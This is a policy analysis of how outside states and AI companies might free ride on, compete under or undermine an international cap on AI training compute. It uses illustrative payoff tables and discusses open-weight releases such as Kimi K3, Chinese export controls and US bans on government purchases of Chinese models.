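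Opportunity seems to matter for states as well as for factions. Ogutcu Fu studied civil-war agreements signed between 1985 and 2004 and the foreign states that had backed a side in the fighting. Agreements lasted longer when relations between those states and the post-war country improved, and broke down sooner when the backers' relations with it diverged. Ogutcu Fu's explanation is that a state with influence over a settlement will support or undermine it depending on how satisfied it is with the result. This evidence comes from civil wars, and good relations might be a result of peace as well as a cause. But the explanation suits a training cap better than sorting states into fixed types does, because an outside government's satisfaction would depend heavily on how the parties treated it.

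### Three kinds of publisher

Three kinds of publisher differ in how they rank the possible outcomes. A free rider most wants the cap to hold for others while it stays outside. Israel is in roughly this position with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restrains its neighbours. A spoiler would rather see the cap collapse. A competitor ranks outcomes by its sales, users or reputation, regardless of whether the cap survives.

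The scores below are invented to illustrate the choice facing a state whose AI industry trails the leaders'. The baseline is a return to unrestricted competition, which scores zero.

| | Joins, cap holds | Stays outside, cap holds | Cap collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground gained on the leaders | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| Less danger from AI | +4 | +3 | 0 |
| Limits on its own companies | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pressure from the parties | 0 | −2 | 0 |
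| **Total** | **+3** | **+5** | **0** |

A state that is behind in AI does best outside a working treaty. Its companies can catch up while the cap holds the leaders back, and it is safer because most of the world has stopped building larger models. If the cap collapsed, the leaders would resume with more chips and more experience, and the state would fall behind again. It therefore usually has good reason to hope the treaty survives, even while refusing to sign.

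Two things could change this. The parties might apply much harsher pressure, including cutting off chips, which would also slow the state's progress in catching up. The pressure might then subtract 5 points instead of 2, and the ground gained might add 1 instead of 4. The government might also think the danger from AI is exaggerated, in which case the points for safety would disappear.

| The outside state's situation | Joins | Stays outside | Cap collapses | Best outcome for it |
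|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears AI, mild pressure | +3 | +5 | 0 | Free riding |
| Fears AI, harsh pressure | +3 | −1 | 0 | Joining |
| Doubts the danger, mild pressure | −1 | +2 | 0 | Free riding |
| Doubts the danger, harsh pressure | −1 | −4 | 0 | Collapse |

With these numbers, a government becomes a spoiler only if it is both sceptical and under harsh pressure. A worried government under harsh pressure joins the treaty, and a sceptical one under mild pressure keeps free riding. The sceptical government under harsh pressure wants the cap gone because joining and staying outside are both worse for it than the treaty's collapse. The parties could win it over by making membership more valuable. MIRI suggests giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses. If that were worth 2 points, joining would rise to +1 and score higher than collapse.

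The same state can also change its mind. Suppose the sceptical government under mild pressure has caught up with the leaders but lacks the chips to get far ahead of them. It would keep its 4 points of ground if the cap collapsed, so collapse would now score +4, compared with +3 for joining and +2 for staying outside. The treaty, which helped it while it was behind, is no longer much use to it. Greenhill and Major would expect this sort of change, and Stedman's greedy type allows for it.

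At the other extreme, a government that fully accepted MIRI's view of the danger wouldn't free ride. MIRI argues that one careless project outside the treaty could kill everyone, including people in the state that hosts it. For such a government, the 3 points for safety would turn into a large loss as soon as its own companies approached superintelligence.

### What a decision to publish reveals

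A free rider that wants the cap to survive may still gain from publishing a model. The free rider in the first row would lose 5 points if the cap collapsed. Suppose that releasing a model brings it 1 point in users and prestige. If the release raises the chance of collapse by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is half a point, so publishing is worthwhile. If it raises the chance by 30 percentage points, the expected loss is 1.5 points, and the free rider should hold the model back.

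A competitor would publish in both cases because it counts only the 1 point. The spoiler in the last row, which gains 4 points from a collapse, would also publish in both. Since any of the three would make a profitable release that does the treaty little harm, such a release is almost no evidence of motive.

A release that loses the company money is better evidence of spoiling. Suppose publishing loses a point because the company gives away something it could have sold. The free rider and the competitor would now keep the model closed. The spoiler would still publish if doing so raised the chance of collapse by 30 percentage points, because its expected gain of 1.2 points outweighs the loss. In practice, the parties would find this hard to judge. Companies often give a product away to earn money from it later, so the parties would have to show that the release made no commercial sense even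 in the long run.

Free riders have another reason to keep their best models closed. When a state is using the treaty to catch up, its companies give away part of its gains by publishing their models, since the states ahead can download them too. Selling access from domestic servers would bring in customers without handing over the weights.

Some states might use a release, or the threat of one, to get better terms. The worried government scores −1 outside the treaty under harsh pressure, but would score +5 under mild pressure. It could threaten to publish an above-cap model unless the parties went back to mild pressure, even though it would not want the cap to collapse. Reiter's findings suggest that this behaviour is common in civil wars, and it is easy to mistake for an attempt to destroy the agreement.

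### Is an above-cap release an attack on the treaty?

Anyone who calls an above-cap release a spoiler move is claiming that it destroys the cap's benefit and that the publisher both foresees and intends this.

The argument for the claim about benefit is that a cap exists to keep dangerous abilities out of everyone's reach, and nobody can recall a published model that has them. But many above-cap releases would not put new dangerous abilities in public hands. Kimi K3, for example, was somewhat weaker than the best closed models already on sale. A cap also delays the development of later models, and it would continue to do so within the treaty states after a release. The claim is convincing for a model that makes a dangerous ability public for the first time, but only partly true for most others.

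Any company able to train such a model would know about the treaty and how much compute its own training had used. It might not know how dangerous the model was, because companies can publish before anyone has finished testing. It might also expect a rival to publish an equally strong model within months, so that its own release would make little difference. Before the release, the parties could answer both excuses by sending the company and its government their test results and a statement of the harm they expected. If the company published anyway, it could hardly say it hadn't foreseen the damage, though it could still say it disagreed with their forecast.

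Intent is the hardest to establish, because a publisher may foresee that a release will damage the treaty without aiming for that. One test is whether the publisher would consider the release a failure if the treaty survived. A spoiler would, but a competitor that had gained ten million users would not. The distinction matters in practice, even if ignoring a foreseen catastrophe is morally almost as bad as aiming at one. An indifferent publisher will stop once it gains more by stopping, while a spoiler loses something it wants whenever the treaty survives.

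The parties don't need to establish a publisher's intent before they protect themselves, because a dangerous model is equally dangerous whether its publisher wanted to make money or cause chaos. The sanctions and stronger measures that MIRI proposes apply to any actor credibly moving towards superintelligence, whatever its reasons.

Intent matters more when the parties choose what to offer or threaten. If they threatened to abandon the cap unless the releases stopped, a free rider would take the threat seriously because it would stand to lose its best outcome. A competitor would probably ignore the threat, and a spoiler would publish again as soon as it could. Stedman likewise objects to the custodians of a peace process threatening to withdraw, because this hurts those who have kept their promises and rewards anyone who wanted the custodians to leave.

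A wrong diagnosis can do harm in either direction. Stedman calls inducement the "default mode" of peacemakers, who tend to offer concessions without asking whether concessions will satisfy the faction they are dealing with. The parties to a training cap could make the opposite mistake by treating a competitor's release as sabotage and punishing its government harshly, which could turn a sceptical free rider into a real spoiler.

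### A secret model and a published one

Two hypothetical outside states each train the same model, using far more compute than the cap allows. One keeps it for its own use, and the parties' intelligence services find out. The other lets its developer publish the weights.

The secret model puts the parties behind the state that built it. They can't examine the model, don't know what the state will do with it, and may fear a military or economic disadvantage. MIRI expects that if parties with their own hardware aren't sure they can stop such a project, they may drop the agreement and join the race. But criminals can't download the model, so only a few people have the abilities the cap was supposed to prevent.

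When an outside state publishes a frontier model, the treaty's parties get the same capability on the same day, which gives them less reason to race, but everyone else gets it too. How much this hurts the treaty depends on why the parties signed it. Governments that mainly wanted to slow down without falling behind a rival might find the release reassuring. Those that wanted to keep a dangerous ability away from the public would see it as a defeat, and their companies would ask why they should keep obeying the cap.

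A government that wanted to wreck the treaty by frightening its members would therefore do better to keep the model private and let them learn that it exists. A spoiler could still publish a model to make the cap look pointless, but it would give up a military and commercial advantage by doing so. Publication on its own is therefore weak evidence of sabotage.

The equality that publication brings would also be temporary, and the parties might fall behind again within months. The publisher would keep its staff, hardware and unfinished work, and it might have a better model that it hadn't released. The MIRI draft's limit on post-training would also hold back the parties but not the outside state.

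### The company's motive and the state's responsibility

A company and its government can want different things. The company may be an ordinary competitor, while the government is a free rider that benefits from the cap and would rather its companies didn't endanger it. That government might quietly restrain the company if a release threatened the treaty. If the treaty parties accused both of sabotage, they could lose the government's help.

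Stedman describes a similar problem with foreign patrons of a spoiler. They have more influence over the spoiler than anyone else, but they are slow to admit what it is doing, partly because groups in their own countries support it. A government that wanted the treaty to fail could also let a company publish its models for commercial reasons and deny responsibility.

That denial would usually succeed in international law. Under Article 2 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The Draft Articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them as a statement of customary law. Article 8 attributes the act of a private person or group to a state if any one of three things is true of that particular act: they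 were in fact acting on the state's instructions, under its direction, or under its control.

Money and general support don't meet this standard. The United States funded and helped to organise the contras, a rebel group in Nicaragua. In 1986, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support but not for the contras' abuses, because Nicaragua hadn't shown that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test, "overall control", which requires a state to help plan and supervise an armed group's operations as well as pay for them. However, that tribunal was deciding which laws of war applied to a conflict, not whether a state was responsible for a wrong.

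Subsidies, cheap electricity and a minister's praise would not make a company's release of a model an act of the state. State ownership would not be enough either, because the law normally treats a company as separate from its owner. The release would count as the state's act if a ministry ordered the company to publish, or if the state used its shares to force the decision. Evidence of such an order would probably be secret, and a government already happy with what its companies were doing would not need to give one.

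Even with evidence that a non-party state ordered an above-cap release, the treaty's parties would have to show a breach, and the release would not violate the treaty. Attribution would matter only if the state owed some other duty, such as one under a Security Council ban. The parties could take lawful but unfriendly steps, such as refusing to sell chips, without proving that the state ordered the release.

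## Why firms and states publish strong models

Companies published the strong open models of 2025 and 2026 when no treaty capped training compute, and they would probably keep publishing for the same reasons after a cap took effect. The parties would need to know these ordinary reasons to recognise a release made for a different one. The table lists five common explanations, which can overlap.

| Reason for publishing | What it predicts | What would count against it |
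|---|---|---|
| Winning customers from closed rivals | Newcomers publish, then charge or close up once they have customers | Publishing with no way to earn from it |
| Too few chips to serve customers | Companies short of chips publish and let others host | Companies with plenty of chips publishing just as much |
| Prestige and recruitment | Companies publish detailed reports and seek attention | Quiet releases with little explanation |
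| National influence | Governments promote publication and foreign adoption | Governments showing no interest, or restricting releases |
| Damage to rivals or to foreign regulation | Companies publish at a loss, on terms that spread the model fastest | Terms that slow the spread in order to bring in money |

### Customers and chips

Moonshot kept the weights of its original Kimi model private, but the model attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish later ones, according to the Interconnected newsletter article *Kimi's Tightrope*. Zhipu, the GLM developer, also had a closed flagship in 2024. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Zhipu's product director, Li Zixuan, as saying the company changed course because DeepSeek-R1 had shown its leaders that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money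 from paid access. Li added that Americans wouldn't accept a Chinese company's paid service anyway, but might accept weights they could run on their own machines without sending data to China.

Publishing its models doesn't seem to have stopped Moonshot from earning money. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reported that the company's annual recurring revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, passed $100 million in early March 2026, a month after Moonshot released Kimi K2.5. By June it had reached $300 million, according to Caixin Global, a Chinese business news outlet. Some of this growth must have come from better models rather than openness.

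Demand soon exceeded Moonshot's supply of chips. After the K2.5 launch, some business customers offered the company tens of millions of dollars in spending commitments and prepayments to get priority. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, told the magazine that publishing the weights lets a company use computing power that others have already paid for. The shortage extends beyond Moonshot. Cheung and Wang cite an account posted online in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power.

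A lack of chips explains why a company would want others to host its model, but not why it would publish the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models through other companies' clouds without publishing the weights. Moonshot could try the same, but it would first have to persuade cloud providers and their customers to trust a closed Chinese model. The chip shortage therefore best explains publication when combined with the need for customers.

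### K3's licence

Moonshot AI's licence for K3 lets anyone download, modify and share the model for free, but a company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million in any 12 months. All of their revenue counts towards the threshold, so Amazon would exceed it even if K3 earned Amazon nothing. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Companies that use K3 only internally are exempt from both requirements.

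The licence for K2 had only the rule about displaying the name, which Willison (2026) quotes in full in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Moonshot added the condition for hosts so that it could take a share of their income. It has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from K3 on their clouds, according to a Reuters report cited in Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*. Moonshot would need no chips of its own to earn this money. The talks were at an early stage, but Moonshot has reportedly signed similar deals with smaller clouds. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot Seeks Revenue-Sharing Deals With US Tech Giants* reports that analysts expect few users to run so large a model themselves, so most would probably go through a host.

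These terms are hard to reconcile with sabotage. A publisher trying to do as much damage as possible would not make the largest hosts negotiate before they could offer the model. The contracts also expose Moonshot to American law. Interconnected explains that courts might not let the US government ban the use of freely downloaded weights, but the government could more easily block a business deal with a Chinese company.

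### Prestige and recruitment

Publishing strong models has brought Chinese start-ups attention that would have been hard to buy. Interconnected notes that almost no one in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers began using its earlier models, and that K3 put the company on the front page of the *New York Times*. Moonshot is reportedly considering a stock market listing in Hong Kong, which a famous product would help.

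Liang has described DeepSeek's motives in similar terms. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Liang called open source more of a cultural act than a commercial one and said that it earns a company respect and helps it attract talent. Liang also thought that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage, because others catch up. A founder has every reason to describe the company's motives flatteringly, but DeepSeek's detailed technical reports are consistent with Liang's account. It is harder to tell how much publishing helps with recruitment, since good researchers might join for the quality of the work alone.

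### Companies that keep their best models closed

Several of the largest Chinese companies don't publish their best models, which suggests that Beijing isn't ordering companies to publish in order to hurt American ones. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. In April 2026, Tencent was selling its flagship Hunyuan models only through its own cloud, and Baidu had kept ERNIE 5.0 closed while publishing older versions, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*. These companies already have many customers and large data centres, so they have less to gain by giving models away.

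Alibaba has changed its policy on publishing weights more than once. It published most of its Qwen models but kept Qwen 3 Max closed. Chinese media then reported an internal dispute between technical staff, who wanted to publish everything, and managers, who cared more about revenue from paid access. Alibaba also kept the best version of Qwen 3.6 closed, but it published the weights of the top Qwen 3.8 model and, like Moonshot, asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher on Chinese technology policy, thinks Alibaba most likely closed Qwen 3.6 for business reasons. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), he points out that Alibaba runs a huge cloud business and can sell other services to customers who come for the model. One would expect engineers and managers to argue over revenue if companies were making these decisions themselves.

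Cost may lead more companies to keep their models closed. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites ChinaTalk's conclusion that Chinese developers won't be able to keep training expensive models and releasing them for free. The article predicts a mix of open and closed models, since both serve China's interests.

### Publishers outside China

American companies publish weights too. Meta did much to popularise the practice with Llama in 2023. OpenAI and Google publish some models but keep their most capable ones closed. The start-up Thinking Machines published Inkling the day before Moonshot launched K3. Reflection AI, another start-up, raised $2 billion in October 2025 on a promise to build open frontier models.

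They have commercial reasons to publish. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run the models it publishes. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Meta's business didn't rely on selling access to models and that he didn't want it to depend on a competitor's. Meta's Llama licence also had a condition much like Moonshot's, though with a far higher threshold. It required companies with more than 700 million monthly users, in practice Meta's largest rivals, to ask for permission.

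The one real difference between the two countries is that the strongest American developers publish models well below their best, while DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their flagships. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) observes that open models from Meta, Google and Nvidia trail the Chinese ones on benchmarks. But DeepSeek and Moonshot are behind the leaders, and a closed model that is only third or fourth best is hard to sell. Meta also published its best models when it was behind OpenAI.

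Many American companies defended open weights after K3's launch. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter on 24 July arguing for targeted rules instead of sweeping restrictions. Caixin Global reports that the letter began with 25 organisations, including Meta and Microsoft, and had 132 within days, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Several signatories sell chips or hosting, so they had money at stake. They were also trying to influence regulation, but through ordinary public lobbying.

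### What Beijing wants

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after K3's launch. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he called on countries to encourage "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He then said that AI must be secure and controllable, and asked for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep it under human control. At the end, he returned to the need to prevent a loss of control.

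Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) presented Xi's speech as a vow to challenge American dominance with open models. Webster reads it as a sign that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance openness against security. He notes that the phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 plan written before modern language models existed. Webster's reading is better, because Xi gave control at least as much space as openness and didn't mention publishing weights.

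Webster argues that Beijing could have stopped companies from publishing and must therefore have considered the risk acceptable so far. One reason may be that Chinese models still trail American ones. If AI develops a dangerous new ability, American companies will probably encounter it first, and Beijing will have time to block similar releases at home. A cap that restrained American companies but not Chinese ones would eventually remove this early warning. Chinese companies would then be the first to encounter new dangers, and Beijing would have reason to be more careful about what they published.

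Cheung and Wang describe China's support for open weights as a calculated strategy that makes up for a shortage of chips, gives Chinese chipmakers models to design for, and spreads Chinese technical standards in developing countries. This support also has a domestic security purpose, since government offices, banks and the army can run a downloaded model offline without fear that a foreign supplier will cut them off. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) describes a cycle in which widespread use helps developers improve their models, and better models attract more users. People had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026.

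Some Chinese writers are explicit about the hope of setting standards. Cheung and Wang quote Zhang Huibin, a law professor, who argues that countries using Chinese open models will naturally accept the standards and rules that come with them. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech, the consultant Kendra Schaefer calls the models' popularity a rare chance to make the world dependent on Chinese technology. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, compares open weights to the subsidised telecoms equipment that China once sold to developing countries. The comparison is limited, because a country that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing does. Any dependence would have to come from related chips, cloud services and later versions of the model.

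All this is good evidence that Chinese officials want influence and think open models help them get it, but weaker evidence that they direct the releases. DigiChina describes K3's launch as "seemingly coordinated" with the conference, but any Chinese company would want to launch a product when the world's press was in Shanghai to write about AI. Samm Sacks, another contributor to the forum, found Moonshot's booth rather bare, with staff offering people who followed the company on social media a chance to win free tokens. Cheung and Wang also accept that Chinese companies would have their own reasons to publish even without a push from the government.

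Wanting influence doesn't make a government hostile to a treaty either. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, urges the United States to make safer open models a national priority so that it doesn't leave the field to China. American officials who took this advice would be pursuing influence in much the same way.

### China's draft export controls

In October 2026, the Chinese government proposed rules that would give it more control over what its companies export. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some used in models and agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it would restrict the deployment of some models overseas but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps and similar services. It would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases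 or academic papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would also prohibit exporting the core technology behind models trained on sensitive national data.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, believes the draft may signal a shift in China's long-standing support for open weights. Before Xi's speech, commerce ministry officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options included a ban on publishing them, which would be much stricter than the draft. On 22 October, an account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global*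 (2026).

The models that matter most for a treaty are those companies haven't published yet. The exemption for public technology wouldn't cover them, and even a simplified licence would require the government's permission. If the final rules require a licence for a new frontier release, Beijing will know about the release in advance and be able to refuse it. It could then hardly claim that it hadn't known about an above-cap release, though allowing a company to publish is different from ordering it to. Foreign governments would also know which ministry to contact before the weights were released.

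### Evidence for deliberate damage

Open Chinese models hurt American companies. Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, says they offer about 90% of the ability at a fraction of the cost, which threatens OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to pay for data centres with customers' fees. Webster suggests that Chinese leaders who resent American chip controls may welcome this harm. Cheung and Wang add that Beijing is taking advantage of Washington's lack of a legal tool for controlling published weights, a gap that Chinese legal scholars have also pointed out.

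People in China have noticed the damage, and some probably enjoy it. But any company that wins customers with a cheaper product hurts its rivals. Releasing K3 was worthwhile for Moonshot whether or not it did any harm, because the model also brings the company customers, publicity and perhaps hosting fees.

The release that came closest to targeting foreign regulation was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, in June 2026. It came out the day after the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the government later lifted. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence with almost no conditions and advertised it as a model that no border could keep from customers. According to Lawfare, the timing was certainly no coincidence. Z.ai can't have built the model in a day, but it could easily have chosen the date and slogan in response to the controls. Rio de Janeiro's city government and a leading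 Japanese AI company also took the opportunity to promote their own models. The controls gave all of them a selling point, and Z.ai benefited without needing to get the controls lifted.

### What would show intent under a treaty

Release dates would be the easiest evidence to collect, but also the most likely to be misread. Suppose that negotiators meet for four weeks a year and a company releases five large models on random dates. The chance that at least one release falls during a meeting is about 33%, so one such release would be weak evidence. The chance that three or more do is only about 0.4%, but a company with that record might only have wanted publicity, as companies do when they launch products at trade fairs. The parties would have a stronger case if the company had delayed a finished model for months to release it during the talks, or had rushed out an unfinished one.

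Publishing a strong model is stronger evidence that a company is a spoiler if it breaks with the company's past practice. Suppose the parties initially see a 5% chance that a company is a spoiler. If it has always published its best models, the probability that it publishes the next one might be 80% if it is an ordinary competitor and 95% if it is a spoiler. Publication then raises the parties' estimate only to about 6%. If the company has always kept its best models closed, those probabilities might be 5% and 50%, and publication would raise the estimate to about a third. These numbers are invented, but they show why Moonshot's record would count in its favour if it published an above-cap model.

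Moonshot publishes partly because it is behind, and the treaty could change that. If a cap held the leaders back until a Chinese company had the best model in the world, that company could charge a high price for access and would have less reason to give the weights away. Publishing them would then look more suspicious than it does today, unless the company still lacked chips or foreigners still refused to use a Chinese service.

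The conditions attached to government funding can be evidence of why a state wants models published. A grant for training a large model is ordinary industrial policy, but a grant paid only if the company publishes the weights shows that the government wants publication. It may want this only to help its own chipmakers and universities. There would be much stronger evidence that the treaty was a motive if the government paid extra for models above the treaty's cap, or compensated a company for hosting fees that it gave up only in the treaty states.

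A directive that named the treaty as its target would be the strongest evidence. Such a directive might leak, as news of the Chinese commerce ministry's private meetings with AI companies did in July, though those meetings were about publishing less.

The parties could also test a publisher's motives by making it an offer to keep the weights private. If a company expected a model to earn $150 million a year in hosting fees, they could offer more than that, in money or in access to customers. A competitor should be interested, while a spoiler would turn down even a generous offer. A refusal wouldn't prove that the company was a spoiler, since it might doubt that the parties would keep paying, or value its reputation for openness more than they had guessed. Paying would also encourage other companies to train large models in the hope of a similar offer, so the parties could not do this often.

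## Banning the use of a published model at home

If a foreign company publishes a model trained with more compute than the cap allows, each party to the treaty can restrict the model within its own territory. It can ban its agencies from buying the model, ban cloud companies from selling access to it, or make it a crime to keep a copy. A rule for a few dozen cloud companies is much easier to enforce than a rule for everyone who could store a copy.

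### Five things a ban can cover

| The ban covers | Who must obey | How officials would find a breach | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchase | Agencies and their contractors | Contract paperwork, audits, whistleblowers | Use the model for private work |
| Commercial hosting | Companies that sell access to models | Public price lists, test purchases | Run their own copy, or buy access from a foreign host |
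| Business use | Every company in the country | Audits, whistleblowers, traces in products | Run the model in secret, or through a foreign subsidiary |
| Private download | Everyone | Records from download sites, searches of computers | Get the file from a friend or a file-sharing network |
| Derivative models | Developers, and anyone who uses what they build | Declarations of origin, comparison with the original | Use a derivative whose origin nobody has noticed |

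Outside government, a ban on hosting the model is the easiest to enforce, because inspectors can find a host the same way customers do. It would affect most users of a model as large as Kimi K3, which few people can run themselves.

A ban on business use is harder to police. The Tom's Hardware article *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that a company can run downloaded weights in a data centre with no outside connection, where regulators can't see which model it is using. Blocking a foreign developer's own website does little better, since users can get around the block with a VPN. Removing the app from stores and restricting payments does discourage use.

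A ban on private downloads would be harder still. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, proposed one in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek-R1 came out. His office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* describes a ban on importing AI technology from China. TechInformed (2025) reported that the bill would bar individuals from downloading models such as R1, with up to 20 years in prison and fines of up to $1 million for a person or $100 million for a company. The bill has not become law. Even penalties that large might not deter many people. If the police caught one downloader in 10,000 and everyone caught paid the full $1 million, the expected fine for downloading would be $100.

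### Government purchases

Congress has gone furthest in restricting government purchases. Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, High Flyer. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* summarises the ban as covering those two companies and High Flyer's associates. The law firm Freshfields' briefing *AI supply chain and security* reads it as also covering any company based in China or under unmitigated Chinese control. On that reading, contractors have to check who made and who owns every AI product they use on a defence or intelligence contract.

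Section 1651 of the Senate's draft for 2027 would settle part of that question by naming ten more developers, including Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu and Minimax. It would also cover derivative models. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) defines a derivative model as one whose weights, parameters or training outputs are "derived in whole or in material part" from another model. The listed methods include fine-tuning, distillation, merging, and quantization, which means storing the weights less precisely to make the file smaller.

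The bill doesn't define "material". Composer 2, which Cursor built using a Kimi model, would probably count as a derivative. Inkling is a less clear case because Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 only to generate early training data. The bill also puts any company that makes a derivative in the same legal category as the Chinese developers. Under a literal reading, an American start-up that published one small model distilled from Alibaba's Qwen would be in that category too.

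Under Section 1652, contractors would have to tell the Pentagon the name, supplier, origin, licence and "lineage" of each model they use, and update the list within 48 hours of a request. Most would try to answer correctly, because lying would put their government business at risk, but they could do so only if their own suppliers had told them the truth.

Neither section was law by mid-October 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported the bill on 15 June, and Senate Democrats blocked it in July because of the war in Iran. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). House Republicans also arranged to attach it to a voter identification bill that had stalled in the Senate. On 15 October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's text in *Important Asia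 Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

The No Adversarial AI Act, a broader proposal from 2025, would cover every federal agency. The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025) describes a public list of foreign adversaries' models that agencies could not buy without an exemption. The government would update the list every 180 days. Developers release models more often than that, so the list would often omit the newest ones unless it covered companies as well as models.

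### Washington after Kimi K3

The Trump administration had already considered going further than procurement. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four measures that officials discussed in 2025:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning about Chinese AI companies.
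- The White House considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules against Chinese open models, using its powers over technology supply chains.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. Some of these officials, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, later left. By early July 2026, members of Congress were asking American companies about their use of Chinese models, according to a CNBC report reposted in Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies* (2026).

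Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. Four days later, Axios reported that a ban was gaining support again. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed-model companies of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Other sources told Axios to expect a slower approach than a ban, in which procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure would persuade American companies to drop the models.

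By the end of that week, the White House had taken a different position. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, defended open models but accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for companies that did this on an industrial scale. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* explained that distinguishing open release from secret distillation could let the government punish Chinese companies without restricting open weights in general.

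The industry's open letter of 24 July had 235 signatories by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The letter argues that closed models can also fail or fall into the wrong hands, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that open models let many more people look for flaws. It also defends distillation as a normal technique. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so over the weekend.

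Anthropic didn't sign, and critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. On 27 July, the deadline for K3's weights, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, which it could do with a model it never published. He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and badly aligned models, but thinks a ban on business use would not help, because the people who attempt such attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American companies. He asks instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. He says the tests would have to be global to work, so China would need to agree.

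The next day, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, published another letter. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Of the documents from those two weeks, this letter is the most relevant to a training cap, though the employees asked for the means to slow down and not for a particular limit.

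The White House therefore responded to a strong foreign open model by targeting the way its developer had allegedly made it. This is only a rough guide to what it would do under a treaty, because in July American companies were free to train models larger than K3 and had done so. If a cap stopped OpenAI and Google from improving their models while foreign developers kept publishing better ones, both companies might ask for the ban they opposed in 2026.

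### The supply-chain power

The strongest existing American power over hosts is the Commerce Department's Information and Communications Technology and Services (ICTS) programme. A 2019 executive order lets the department block deals in technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction if it finds an unacceptable risk to national security. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that the department could use this power to stop American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending customers' requests to Chinese services, and discusses two precedents.

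In June 2024, the department banned the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Russian law can compel the company to help the intelligence services, and antivirus software has privileged access to the computers it protects. The department judged this risk unacceptable however well the software worked. Kaspersky had to stop selling to new American customers in July and stop sending updates at the end of September, but people who already had the software could keep using it without penalty.

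This worked because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. A downloaded copy of K3 needs nothing more from Moonshot. A Kaspersky-style ban would stop American hosts from signing contracts with Moonshot, but the copies already in the country would work as well as before.

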